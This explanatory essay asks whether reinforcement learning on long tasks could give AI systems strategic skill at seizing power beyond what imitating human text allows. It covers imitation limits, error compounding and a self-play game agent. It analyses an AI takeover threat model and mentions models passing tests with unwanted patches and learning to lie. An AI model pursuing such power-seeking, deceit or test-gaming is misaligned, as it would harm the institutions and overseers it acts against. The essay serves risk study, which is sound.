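# Reinforcement learning on long tasks as a source of strategic skill beyond imitation

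## The argument and the training methods it compares

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a system acts, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The main alternative is imitation, in which engineers collect examples of what people wrote or did and adjust the system until its output resembles them. Developers use both to build large language models, the systems behind current chatbots and coding tools. The difference matters in the study of AI risk because it bears on how soon, if ever, an AI system could be skilled enough to seize power from human institutions.

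Some people expect that skill to come late, because of what the training data lacks. Their argument has two steps:

- (A) Human writing holds few detailed accounts of successful seizures of power.
- (B) The record that a system learned from limits its strategic skill.

So skill at takeover should arrive late, well after skill at something like programming, where the record is enormous.

The best defence of step (A) is the distinction Reed (2026) draws in *The Goodhart Singularity* between text that describes a task and text that records someone doing it. This distinction addresses the obvious objection that there are already many books about coups and revolutions. A reader can learn from a history of a coup who held the radio station by dawn, but seldom what the plotters knew at each hour or which officers they decided not to approach. Reed argues that for most tasks the training text is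 description, commentary and advice of this kind, and he compares this to training AlphaZero, a game-playing system, on chess commentary instead of chess games. Code is the exception, because a programmer's work consists of text and much of it is public.

Reed disputes the idea that a data centre full of automated AI researchers would quickly produce a system better than people at everything. He is not writing about takeover in particular, but he does apply his point to winning the American presidency. He also expects that a misaligned system that broke out of such a data centre would do about as well as he does at *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that lasts around twelve hours. He prepares for weeks using strategy threads, then finds his plans worthless about five minutes into the game.

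Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of data shortage: too little data of a kind one already has (quantity), data that shows a skill at too low a level (quality), and data that leaves a skill out altogether (coverage). Its example of missing coverage is a collection of finished financial spreadsheets with no record of how anyone built them. The books about coups have the same defect, so more of them would not help much.

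Step (B) is less clear, because "limits" can mean two things. It can mean that no amount of training lifts a system above what the record demonstrates, or that a thin record makes learning slower and more expensive. The argument sounds strongest when readers don't distinguish the two meanings.

### The reply in four premises

The main reply is that trial and error does not need a record of success. It has four premises:

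1. RL learns from outcomes, so the record does not bound the skill it produces.
2. This works for language models, on long tasks, at an affordable cost, and developers do it.
3. Skill learned on the available tasks transfers to gaining power.
4. The skill that transfers is enough to matter against human opposition.

The conclusion is that gaps in the record do not set a cap on a system's skill at gaining power.

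Premise (1) is enough on its own to refute (B) as a general law, since a single system that learned a skill nobody had demonstrated would be a counterexample. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing itself, without human games. The other three premises are needed to connect that result to the case people worry about, because Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and AlphaGo Zero is not a language model.

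The critics mostly dispute these later premises. Reed largely accepts (1), since he thinks systems get good at anything through practice, but he denies that AI companies can provide that practice outside programming. He thinks a simulated election would be inadequate because nobody inside the data centre could tell whether a high score on it meant a better chance of winning a real one, and because the preferences of real voters and customers are revealed only when those people act. This is an objection to (2) and (3). However, Reed expects companies to obtain the missing practice by deploying their systems throughout the economy, and he says outright that he does not think superintelligence is impossible. His version of the scarce-examples argument, the fullest current one, therefore supports a delay rather than a permanent cap.

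Forethought holds that RL can already produce training data above the level of human experts, which supports (1), but that what systems learn from RL still seems to generalise rather poorly, which counts against (3). In an older essay from the GPT-3 period, *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman question (2) and (4). They suspect that the training signal weakens as tasks get longer, and that events involving many people are too chaotic for better planning to give much of an advantage.

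Even if all four premises hold, they do not show that takeover skill will come soon. "No cap" describes what a system can eventually reach. How soon it gets there depends on how many attempts it needs, how long each one takes, and who pays for them. Suppose a system could learn to win elections, but only after fighting ten thousand complete campaigns. Its skill would have no cap, but nobody would ever see the result. "Affordable" in premise (2) does not settle the timing either, since a developer might be able to afford a training programme that takes twenty years. If Anyone Builds It also separates the two claims. It argues that nothing in principle stops a student from surpassing its teachers, then concedes that modern language models look "not quite there yet", though a later note on the page adds that some have since begun to do novel mathematics.

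Conversely, even if takeover skill is far off because practice is scarce or expensive, it does not follow that the written record sets an upper limit on that skill.

### How developers build a language model

Whether the record limits a system depends on how it learned, and current language models learn in three stages. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) describes these stages and gives their formulas. The example throughout is a bug in an invoicing program that leaves customers who signed up on the 31st without an invoice in thirty-day months.

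In **pretraining**, the first stage, the developer gathers text from the web, books and code, typically between 5 and 50 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and trains a neural network to predict each token from the ones before it. The training text may include the invoicing program, the customer's complaint and the edit that fixed it. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If an engineer gives it the faulty file, it may continue with a repair. It may just as easily add another function with the same mistake, because plenty of public code contains mistakes and the training rewarded similarity to public code.

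Next comes **fine-tuning on demonstrations**. An engineer works through the bug and records the session: read the complaint, run the program with a date of 31 January, watch it fail, find the line, change it, run the tests. The developer then trains the model on many such sessions. Lambert puts the number of examples at about ten thousand for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and about a million for the open model Tülu 3 in 2024. The quantity that training drives down is

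$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,\,y^\star)} \sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta\left(y^\star_t \mid x,\, y^\star_{<t}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $y^\star$ is what the engineer wrote, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the network's rule for assigning a probability to each possible next token. Each of the engineer's tokens adds about 0.7 to the total if the model gave it a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of one in a hundred. Pretraining uses the same sum, with ordinary text in place of the demonstrations, so both stages count as imitation. The sum does not depend on whether the invoices go out. If the engineer's repair is clumsy, the model learns the clumsy repair, and any probability it gives to a neater one raises the total.

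**Reinforcement learning** drops the demonstration. The developer puts the model in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the project, with the complaint and the means to open files and run commands. The model makes an attempt, perhaps forty actions long, and at the end a program runs the tests. One complete attempt of this sort is an episode. Say the model makes sixteen attempts and three pass. Those three score 1, the rest score 0, and the training step makes the actions in the three successes more likely next time. In general the aim is to raise

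$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}$ is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$, $T$ is the last step, and $\gamma$ is a number, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. If the only reward is 1 for passing the tests at the end, and $\gamma$ is 1, then $J$ is just the chance that an attempt passes.

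The two formulas differ in the way premise (1) describes. The imitation loss contains the engineer's text $y^\star$, while the RL objective averages over episodes that the model itself produced and contains no human answer. A repair that no engineer has written therefore scores as well as a familiar one if the tests pass. Human text still influences RL, because the model's early attempts come from what it learned by imitation. If all sixteen attempts fail, every score is 0 and there is no success to reinforce.

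The score is also only as good as the tests behind it, since a model can pass them with a patch that no one would want. Reed cites a finding that human maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the submissions that automatic grading had accepted on SWE-bench, a collection of real repair tasks. RL replaces a system's dependence on an engineer's demonstrations with dependence on the engineer's tests. This is often worthwhile for software, but it is much less clear what would serve as the test for a political campaign.

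Some RL on language models works differently. In RL from human feedback, which made the early chatbots pleasant to use, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and that prediction becomes the reward. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. This method is designed to stay close to human judgement, so it gives the reply little support. RL with checkable answers became prominent in 2025, much of it on mathematics problems where the model writes one response and receives one score. Lambert describes 2026 as the phase of "agentic" training, in which a model takes many turns and its surroundings change as it acts. His description supports the part of premise (2) about what developers do, but it doesn't establish how well the method works or what it costs.

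### What "long" means

The horizon of an action is the number of steps between it and the last consequence that counts towards the score. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on language-model agents, applies the word to a whole task and defines it as the number of decisions, actions or interactions needed to complete the task. When a task is scored only at the end, the horizon of its first action is nearly the same as the horizon of the whole task.

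Chen and colleagues rightly complain that people confuse horizon with context length and long-term memory. Context length is the number of tokens a model can take in at once. Long-term memory is the whole system's ability to keep information from one step or session available later. All three can vary separately, so a bigger context window does not by itself show that a model can handle longer horizons. A repair that takes three hundred steps has a long horizon even if the surrounding software keeps summarising old steps and the model only ever receives a few pages. A model that answers one question about a very long document uses a lot of context but has a horizon of one step. An assistant that stores a user's preferences between short chats has memory but no long task.

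The phrase "time horizon" adds to the confusion. It usually refers to a measure of ability, the length of task a system can complete at a fixed success rate, often 50%. Task length here means the working time a person would need.

The number of steps in a task is also different from the calendar time it takes. A coding agent can take several hundred steps in an afternoon, while a campaign for office might depend on a few dozen decisions over a year. Barak and Edelman reserve "long-term" for goals that require planning over large scales of time, complexity and numbers of agents, and they class winning a chess game or writing software to a specification as short-term. By their standard, a three-hundred-step code repair is still a short-term task. Success on long coding tasks is therefore evidence that an agent can handle many steps, but rather weak evidence that it can plan over many months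 or around many people.

### Strategic competence

Strategic competence, the skill in dispute, is the ability to choose long sequences of actions that reach a goal while other agents respond and may resist. It is close to strategizing, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom included in a list of possible AI "superpowers" that Barak and Edelman discuss. Bostrom's term means making long-term plans to achieve distant goals, and the definition here adds opponents. Repairing the invoicing program involves no opponent, so even a brilliant repair shows no strategic competence in this sense. Premise (3) therefore has to cover transfer to tasks with opponents as well as transfer to a different subject. Ajeya Cotra's scenario of a single model trained on many kinds of computer work depends on much the same transfer.

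Factual knowledge is different from strategic skill. Reed gives the example of the card game *Dominion*, which has plenty of strategy advice online. Claude, Anthropic's language model, writes persuasively about the game but, by his account, is not great at it. He thinks this is because its training rewarded advice that looks good, and nothing in that training depended on winning.

Strategic competence also does not seem to be the same as quick and accurate thinking in general. Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance examinations, in which men who later ran companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, future mayors about 0.6, and future doctors about 1.2. This is suggestive at most, because the scores of people who get such jobs are little evidence of who does them well.

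Deceptive skill also needs separate treatment, in this case because models have plenty of examples to imitate. Dearnaley (2023), in *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit*, observes that pretraining text contains many millions of examples of people lying, and that language models plainly learn from them. When he asked an early ChatGPT model to lie about where the Eiffel Tower is, it said Antarctica. The lie was poor, but the model needed no special training to produce it. In his account, deceit becomes a serious danger only when a system can also stick to a plan over an extended period. Someone who fully accepts (A) and (B) could therefore still expect models to become capable liars early and to develop long-range planning only later.

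The four premises concern only strategic ability, though the risk also depends on the wish to gain power. Either can exist without the other. A chess program has considerable strategic competence within its game and no aims outside it, and a person can want power badly but be hopeless at getting it.

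## What a system can and cannot learn by imitating human text

Step (B), the claim that the written record limits a system's strategic skill, is most likely to be true of a system that learns only by imitation. Pretraining scores a network on how well it predicts the next token, so it rewards matching what people wrote and how often they wrote it.

Suppose the training text contains many advisers who face the same kind of choice between two options, and each of them recommends the better option 70% of the time. A model that gives the better option a probability of $p$ has an average loss of

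$$-0.7\ln p - 0.3\ln(1-p)$$

This loss is lowest, at 0.61, when $p$ is 0.7. A model that puts 99% on the better option has a loss of 1.39, more than twice as high, because the loss is very large whenever an adviser picks the worse option. So if a model could give better advice than the advisers, training would push it back towards their mixture of good and bad advice.

### The case for a ceiling

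In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) doubt that imitation will remain a competitive way to build agents that do what their users want. They argue that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source, though it may work faster and more consistently. They also point out that actions reveal little of the planning and intuition behind them. An engineer may solve a problem through an analogy with something in another field, and a recording of the session will show the solution without the analogy that led to it.

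In a simple setting the ceiling is a matter of arithmetic. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, consider $k$ experts who all face the same situations and contribute equally to the training data. A perfect imitator $\hat f$ reproduces the experts' average behaviour, so its expected score $R$ is the average of their scores:

$$R(\hat f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_i R(f_i)$$

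If an imitator picks its actions with the same probabilities as a group of experts, its expected performance equals the group's average, which can't be higher than the best expert's. Unlimited data would not change this.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) suggests a looser limit. It treats a language model as a predictor of whatever the data collection would pick up, so nobody can get something out of the model that could never have entered the data. But a prompt can describe events that never happened. A user can supply the start of a research project and ask for the results a year later, and a good predictor then has to work out what the researcher would have done in between. A perfect predictor of humans is therefore limited to what some conceivable human could have written, which may be well above anything in the training data. Hubinger and colleagues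 hope to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of models in this way.

Human data may also run out as a source of progress. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading RL researchers, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that this point is near. They expect agents to learn mostly from experience, meaning data that the agents generate by acting and seeing what happens. This is mainly an argument about the pace of progress, so it supports only the weaker reading of (B).

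Another of Sutton's arguments would apply even if text were plentiful. In a Sequoia Capital interview, *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and Khurram Javed defend what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent must keep updating its approximations. On this view, a fixed body of text is inadequate, and they call synthetic data "a big mistake". A fixed simulator is inadequate too, so their argument also counts against training a strategist in simulation.

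### Mistakes that compound over long tasks

A real imitator also makes mistakes in copying, and on a long task one mistake can lead to others. Suppose a coding agent trained on recorded engineering sessions deletes a file at step ten that no engineer in the recordings ever deleted. The recordings don't show what to do next, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and it drifts further from anything in its training.

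Ross and Bagnell gave the classical analysis of this problem in 2010. Let $e$ be the chance of a mistake at each step while the agent is still in situations that the expert visited, let $T$ be the number of steps, and count a cost of 1 for every bad step. In the worst case every step after the first mistake is bad as well. A mistake at step one then costs $T$, a mistake at step two costs $T-1$, and so on, so the expected cost is at most

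$$e\,\big[T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big] = \frac{eT(T+1)}{2} \;\le\; eT^2$$

For an error rate of 1% and a task of 50 steps, $eT^2$ is 25 bad steps, or half the task, though the more exact sum is about 13. If an expert can correct the learner in the situations it gets itself into, it learns how to recover. Each mistake then leads to about one bad step, and the expected total is about $eT$, which is 0.5. With 500 steps, $eT^2$ is 2,500 and $eT$ is 5. Since a 500-step task can't have more than 500 bad steps, the bound for pure imitation no longer guarantees anything.

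Correction helps only if mistakes are recoverable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) measures recoverability with a number $\mu$, the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over immediately. With correction, the total reward lost is roughly $\mu e T$. For most coding mistakes $\mu$ is small, because the agent can restore the file. In a conspiracy $\mu$ may be as large as the reward for the whole task, because once someone has confided in the wrong officer, even an expert plotter may have no good move left. Correction then loses its advantage.

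However, Foster and colleagues also show that pure imitation can work better than the classical analysis suggests. They study imitation with the logarithmic loss, which language models use, and start with an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. If one network handles every step, the shortfall against the expert grows only in proportion to $T$, even without correction. If the total reward has a fixed range, such as 1 for success and 0 for failure, the shortfall need not grow with $T$. Consistent with this, in their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer versions of the task did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert. Length also made little difference in simplified text-generation experiments, though those results were less clean.

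These guarantees assume the network can represent the expert's policy exactly. Foster and colleagues find that when experts vary their behaviour, quadratic growth in error can be unavoidable unless mistakes are recoverable. Human strategists do vary their behaviour, and they often act on information they don't write down, which makes them look more random than they are. Compounding error is therefore still a plausible problem for a system that imitates them, though imitation doesn't always lead to it.

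The new bounds also matter for (B). They limit how far an imitator can fall short of the recorded expert, who may not be skilled, and they shrink as the number of recorded attempts grows. With few recordings, an imitator is not guaranteed to match even a mediocre plotter.

### Whether imitation can copy learning

People also get better with practice. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that a system can't acquire this ability by imitation. If it could, gaps in the record would matter only at the start, because the system could learn the rest as it ran. Byrnes uses "continual learning" to mean permanently changing one's own weights (the adjustable numbers in a network, or their equivalent in the brain) and becoming more competent over time, as an RL system does during training or a human brain does over a lifetime. A language model's weights stay fixed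 once training ends, so to imitate someone over months of learning, it would have to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes without changing any of its own.

Byrnes illustrates this with a thought experiment in the comments on *You can’t imitation-learn how to continual-learn*. Someone trains a language model on text with all linear algebra removed, then puts linear algebra textbooks in its context window and asks hard questions that go beyond them. He predicts that the model would fail. Nobody can understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and the model would have to rebuild all the concepts for each token, in a single pass through a limited number of layers. A human student could study for weeks, and her brain would change as she learned.

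A commenter replied that a model can write explanations for itself and read them back, so that each pass starts from a better summary than the last. The commenter added that RL could train the model to write useful explanations. Byrnes answered that such notes are only more textbook material. Nobody has run the experiment, and the commenter agreed that current models would fail it, so the dispute is about whether larger models with more RL would fail too. Byrnes warns readers not to conclude from his post that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

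How much Byrnes's argument matters for strategy depends on how new the ideas have to be. Linear algebra consists of many concepts that build on one another, whereas a politician adapting to a rival's change of tactics usually needs no new concepts, only a reliable record of what the rival did. The argument therefore makes it hard to see how an imitator could invent a new science, but it is a much weaker reason to think that an imitator couldn't adjust a campaign.

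A reader raised a different objection in the discussion of another of Byrnes's posts from 2026, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence). The reader argued that people invented writing, so a system that couldn't invent such things would be a bad imitation of people. Byrnes replied that a model trained on the diaries of a thousand people who spent a month learning category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, would know category theory and all the usual beginners' misconceptions. He thinks it would not have learned the general process of making sense of a subject, at least not well enough to found a new field. If he is right, "some conceivable human" is the correct ceiling in principle, but imitation falls far short of it in practice.

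### How an imitator can beat its sources

An imitator can outperform the best expert it learned from if its temperature is low. Temperature is a setting that controls how a language model picks from its probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the model picks each option as often as its probability implies. Near 0, it almost always picks the most probable option. In the example of the advisers, a temperature of 1 is like asking one adviser at random, who is right 70% of the time, while a temperature near 0 is like taking a majority vote. With three independent advisers, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With 101 independent advisers, the majority is almost always right.

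Zhang and colleagues tested this on chess. They trained networks to predict the next character in records of human games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or a view of the board. Separate networks trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks with limits of 1000 and 1300 both played at around 1500, well above anyone in their training data. Most of the gain came from a small number of positions, which fits the idea that a vote removes occasional blunders.

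The network trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training data had too little variety, and they measured less variety in the moves of higher-rated groups. They reason that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player in the same way.

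This experiment shows that an imitator can beat its source. But the improvement stopped at a rating of about 1500, which is what Lichess gives to newcomers, and Zhang and colleagues say that removing errors is not evidence of solutions beyond the reach of human experts. Voting can also reduce accuracy. If each of the three advisers is right only 40% of the time, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

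A model can also benefit from different people knowing different things. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) invented a world of fictional facts, gave simulated experts partial and often mistaken knowledge of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote. When a hundred experts each knew a random 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of questions correctly, because the experts made different errors and the right answer remained the most common one. In another test, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts but wrote mostly about a speciality. With enough of these experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate.

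Abreu and colleagues found it harder to get a model to combine facts when no single expert knew all of them. For example, one expert might know who invented a device and another might know where that inventor was born, and the model has to name the birthplace of the device's inventor. The model answered 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for a baseline that used simple shortcuts. Its accuracy rose above 60% when it could write out the intermediate step.

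This matters for (B) because a plan for gaining power might consist largely of well-documented pieces, such as law, logistics, finance and persuasion, that no document has combined. The evidence is thin, though, because it involves joining two facts, while such a plan would require joining hundreds of judgements about people who respond to the planner's actions. Abreu and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework leaves out "skill discovery".

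Eliezer Yudkowsky gives another reason to reject the idea of a ceiling in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), arguing that predicting a text can take more skill than writing it. One of his examples is a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply the primes, but a model that reads the product first has to factorise it to predict what follows, which is far harder. Similarly, a historian can look up whether a garrison changed sides, but a model predicting the historian's sentence has to work out from the earlier pages what the garrison would do.

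Yudkowsky is right that the training objective doesn't limit a model to the ability of the people who wrote the text. A model can keep reducing its loss after it understands events better than they did. Training may not get that far, and he grants that a language model won't learn to factorise large numbers from such lists. Skill at prediction also doesn't lead to good action by itself. If a user gives a superb predictor the first half of a mediocre general's orders, it will continue with mediocre orders. Byrnes, who cites the essay as a more pessimistic view than his own, doesn't accept its argument. Still, a model could learn a good deal about how people respond to threats and offers, and use that knowledge in its own plans only after some further training.

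### What people have written about seizing power

How much of this helps with gaining power depends on what the record contains. Edward Luttwak published *Coup d'État: A Practical Handbook* in 1968, and generals, ministers and chief executives have been writing memoirs for centuries. A system can also learn from military manuals, business-school cases on hostile takeovers, transcripts of conspiracy trials and a great deal of fiction. A few sources record what people said and wrote as events unfolded, which is the kind of text that Reed finds so scarce. President Nixon recorded his own conversations in the White House, and American regulators published a large archive of emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001.

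However, there are very few cases by the standards of machine learning. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of them successful. By contrast, the Lichess archive that Zhang and colleagues used held about a billion games and recorded every move by both players.

Accounts of coups leave out most of the moves. Some of the skill was never put into words, since an experienced politician may sense that an ally is about to defect without being able to explain how. Other parts were secret, and people who have seized power have good reasons not to reveal them. The record also has almost no feedback on individual choices, because hundreds of decisions share a single outcome and rejected plans were never tried. When a plot fails, historians can argue for decades about whether the timing was wrong or a general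 lost his nerve, because nobody can rerun the plot with a different general.

These gaps also weaken the ways an imitator can outperform its sources. Taking a majority vote across sources cancels their errors only if those errors are independent, but historians of the same coup rely on the same few documents and all know how it ended. Learning from specialists works when people write most about what they know best, but those with the best knowledge of a successful conspiracy often write the least about it. Combining knowledge from different fields should be less affected, because law and logistics each have a large literature.

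Even a complete archive of human plotting would be only a partial guide for an AI system, because people have different abilities and limits. Human conspirators could meet their allies in person, but none could run a thousand copies of himself, so a system that imitated the best of them would be copying solutions to a somewhat different problem.

### How much of step (B) survives

The chess networks show that (B) is false as a strict law, even for pure imitation. A weaker version looks about right. An imitator can be more reliable than the people it learned from and know far more than any one of them, but there is no good evidence that imitation alone can make it far better than the best of them at a skill that needs practice. Where the record is patchy, as it is on seizing power, it may not even get close to the best. The likely result is a very well-read adviser with poor practical judgement,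 rather like Claude at *Dominion* in Reed's account.

This weaker version applies only while AI systems are trained to imitate human behaviour. Byrnes, who firmly believes that imitation has limits, thinks that a system which searches for actions that achieve a result can go arbitrarily far beyond human data. His evidence is that people invented language, science and industry without any training data from outside. He expects a new kind of AI to go beyond human data in this way but doubts that language models will, partly because, as he says in *Foom & Doom 2*, he attributes their competence largely to imitation. The argument that scarce examples will place a lasting limit on takeover skill therefore depends on the further claim that AI systems will keep getting most of their skill by imitation.

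## How reward at the end of a long task teaches strategy nobody demonstrated

Games are the easiest place to check premise (1), that the skill RL produces is not limited by the written record, because a researcher can train a system without the human record and then play it against the best humans. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) did this in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. Generals.io is a browser strategy game with several thousand active players. Their system started from random weights and never trained on a human game.

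Two players compete on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells. Each starts with a single cell, the general, and loses if the opponent captures it. A general produces one unit of army every other turn, and each ordinary cell a player owns gains one unit every 50 turns. Neutral castles hold 40 to 50 units and, once captured, produce army at the same rate as a general. Opposing armies cancel one for one when they meet. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them, though a scoreboard shows the opponent's total land and army. The game tests strategic competence in a small way, because players have incomplete information, face an opponent who resists, and must use army now for benefits that come much later.

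### One round of training

The network receives what one player can see and some memory of what that player saw earlier. Its policy gives each possible move a probability, and a second output, the critic, estimates the final score from the current position, though neither is useful until training begins to improve them.

A round of training begins with each GPU running 512 games in parallel for 512 turns, with the same network choosing the moves for both players. The winner of a game scores 1, the loser scores −1, and nothing else earns points. A game that reaches 2,048 turns scores 0 for both players. The average game lasts about 730 turns, so an opening move may come hundreds of turns before any score.

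The next step is to compute each move's advantage, which is how much better things went after it than the critic had predicted. Suppose the critic rates a position at 0, an even game. The player sends an army into the fog and finds the enemy general undefended, and the critic's estimate rises to 0.8. That move gets a positive advantage. If the army had walked into an ambush, the advantage would have been negative.

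Training then changes the network's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \hat{A}_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

where $a_t$ is the move at turn $t$, $h_t$ is what the player has seen up to then, $\hat{A}_t$ is the estimated advantage, and $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest. In words, the update makes each move more likely if its advantage was positive and less likely if it was negative, and a larger advantage means a stronger push. This is the policy gradient.

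Imitation has no advantage term, so it gives equal weight to every action that a person took. Straka and colleagues neither trained a policy to copy moves from human games nor used those games to produce a starting policy.

This can teach a strategy that nobody demonstrated. Suppose that in some position the policy attacks 90% of the time and goes for a castle 10% of the time. Attacking wins half the games, for an average score of 0, while the castle wins 60%, for an average of 0.2. An accurate critic predicts an average score of $0.9 \times 0 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.02$. Attacking therefore has an advantage of −0.02 and the castle 0.18, so the castle becomes more likely in the next round without anyone having to know beforehand that it was the better choice.

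A big change based on one batch of games could wreck the policy, so Straka and colleagues use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a version of the policy gradient that limits each step. Let $\rho_t$ be the new probability of a move divided by its probability when the games were played. PPO raises

$$\mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big]$$

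where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest end of that range. The final agent used $\epsilon = 0.2$. If a good move had a probability of 10%, the objective gains nothing from raising it above 12% in that round. For a bad move, it gains nothing from going below 8%. These limits still allow large changes over time, since a dozen rounds of 20% increases would take a move from 10% to almost 90%.

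After the update, the network plays a new batch of games against itself, and the cycle repeats tens of thousands of times. The opponent improves as fast as the learner, so a trick that works only against weak play no longer has a positive advantage.

### How the horizon decides which strategies pay

Capturing a castle takes 40 to 50 units, and the castle then produces one unit every other turn, so replacing those units takes 80 to 100 turns. A player who cared only about the size of their army 50 turns from now would never capture one.

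The discount factor $\gamma$, which makes later rewards count for less, has a similar effect. Suppose for a moment that units of army were the reward. A castle yields half a unit per turn on average, so its total discounted output is

$$0.5\,(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots) = \frac{0.5}{1-\gamma}$$

This comes to 50 units when $\gamma$ is 0.99, slightly more than the typical cost of about 45. When $\gamma$ is 0.98, it comes to only 25 units, so the castle is a bad investment. A designer who changes $\gamma$ by one hundredth can therefore change whether investing is worthwhile, even though the rules of the game stay the same.

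This calculation is only an illustration, because the real agent is rewarded for winning and gets nothing for units. A castle is worth taking if it raises the chance of winning, which depends partly on whether the opponent can attack while the army is depleted. Straka and colleagues also set $\gamma$ to 1, so a win counts the same however late it comes. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, a win 730 turns away would be worth less than a thousandth of an immediate one.

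Matej Straka explains why the discount factor $\gamma$ matters in a walkthrough of the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026). An agent with a lower $\gamma$ stalls when it is losing, because a delayed −1 counts for less. When it is winning, it rushes to collect its reward and takes risks that let the opponent back into the game. At $\gamma = 1$, it has no reason to do either because the timing of the reward doesn't change its value.

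### Exploration and credit assignment

A long horizon makes a slow strategy worth learning, but the agent still has to try the strategy and then recognise that it helped.

Getting the policy to try a strategy in the first place is the problem of exploration. In the castle example, if the policy went for the castle once in a thousand games instead of once in ten, the average push towards it would be about ninety times weaker. If it never went for the castle, there would be no push. Straka and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for keeping the probabilities spread out, so that the policy does not settle too early on one way of playing.

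Exploration is hardest at the start of training, when the network moves at random. On a full-size map the two generals start at least 17 steps apart, so random moves almost never capture the enemy general. Straka and colleagues report that training directly on such maps was not effective because wins were too rare to learn from. They solved this by first placing the generals only 2 to 6 steps apart, where random moves sometimes win. They then widened the range in stages, to 4–8, 6–13, 11–17 and finally 17–28 steps. The agent moved up a stage when it won at least 60% of 512 test games against an opponent that moved at random.

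This curriculum contains no human play, but it does reflect human judgement about how to make the game easier. It also requires designers to control the starting position, which they can do in a simulator but mostly cannot in a real political campaign.

Imitation is the more common way to get the first successes, and language models normally start with it. The AI researcher Jason Wei writes in *Life lessons from reinforcement learning* that imitation's role is to get the success rate above zero, after which it is better for a model to learn from its own attempts.

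Credit assignment is the problem of working out which moves helped. A player can blunder on turn 40 and still win on turn 700, and the final score then counts in favour of the blunder as well as every other move. Over enough games the blunder lowers the win rate, but the effects of hundreds of other moves make this very hard to detect.

The critic makes this easier by giving a verdict before the game ends. At each turn, the training method computes how far the critic's estimate $V$ moved, counting any reward $r_t$ that arrived:

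$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$$

The advantage of a move is a weighted sum of these changes from that turn onwards:

$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much weight the sum gives to later turns. At $\lambda = 0$, it uses the critic's estimate one turn later, which is steady but may be wrong. At $\lambda = 1$ (and $\gamma = 1$), it uses the actual result of the game, which is correct but very noisy. The final agent used $\lambda = 0.9$, so a change in the critic's estimate ten turns after a move has a weight of 35%, and a change 80 turns after has a weight of about 0.02%.

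The units that a castle eventually produces come far too late to affect the advantage calculated for capturing it. That advantage depends on whether the critic raises its estimate of the player's chance of winning within a few turns of the capture. The critic has to learn to do this from experience, first for positions near the end of a game, where the result is only a few turns away, and then for the earlier positions that lead to them. The player can then learn a strategy whose benefits take hundreds of turns to appear, but only if the critic's estimates are good.

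People can also supply some of this judgement by giving points during the game for signs of progress, which is called reward shaping. In the usual form, the designer writes a function $\Phi$ that is higher when the player has more land and army than the opponent, and adds $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a move from position $s$ to position $s'$. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\Phi$ set to zero at the end of the game, these additions sum to an amount that depends only on the starting position, so they don't change which policy is best, but they give the agent feedback on every turn.

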